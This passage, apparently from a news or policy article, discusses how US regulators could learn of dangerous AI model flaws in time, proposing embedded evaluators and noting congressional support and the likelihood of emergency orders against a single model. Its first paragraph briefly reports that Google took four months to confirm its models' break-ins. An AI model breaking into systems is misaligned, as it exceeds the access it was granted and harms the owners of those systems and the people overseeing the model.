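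The regulator would also need to find out in time. Google, for example, took four months to confirm its models' break-ins. Embedded evaluators who report to both the government and the company could prevent such delays, and their findings would be harder to dismiss than anonymous complaints.

Political support for such a law is growing. After the report by Mills, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year, according to IBTimes UK, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to hear from the employees directly. But Trump still opposes binding limits, and a divided Congress would need either his signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to enact them. The most likely binding action in the near future is therefore an emergency order against a single model after someone demonstrates a dangerous flaw. Without a law that sets the threshold, the evidence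 required and the condition for resuming, officials would have to decide these during the emergency, as they did in June.
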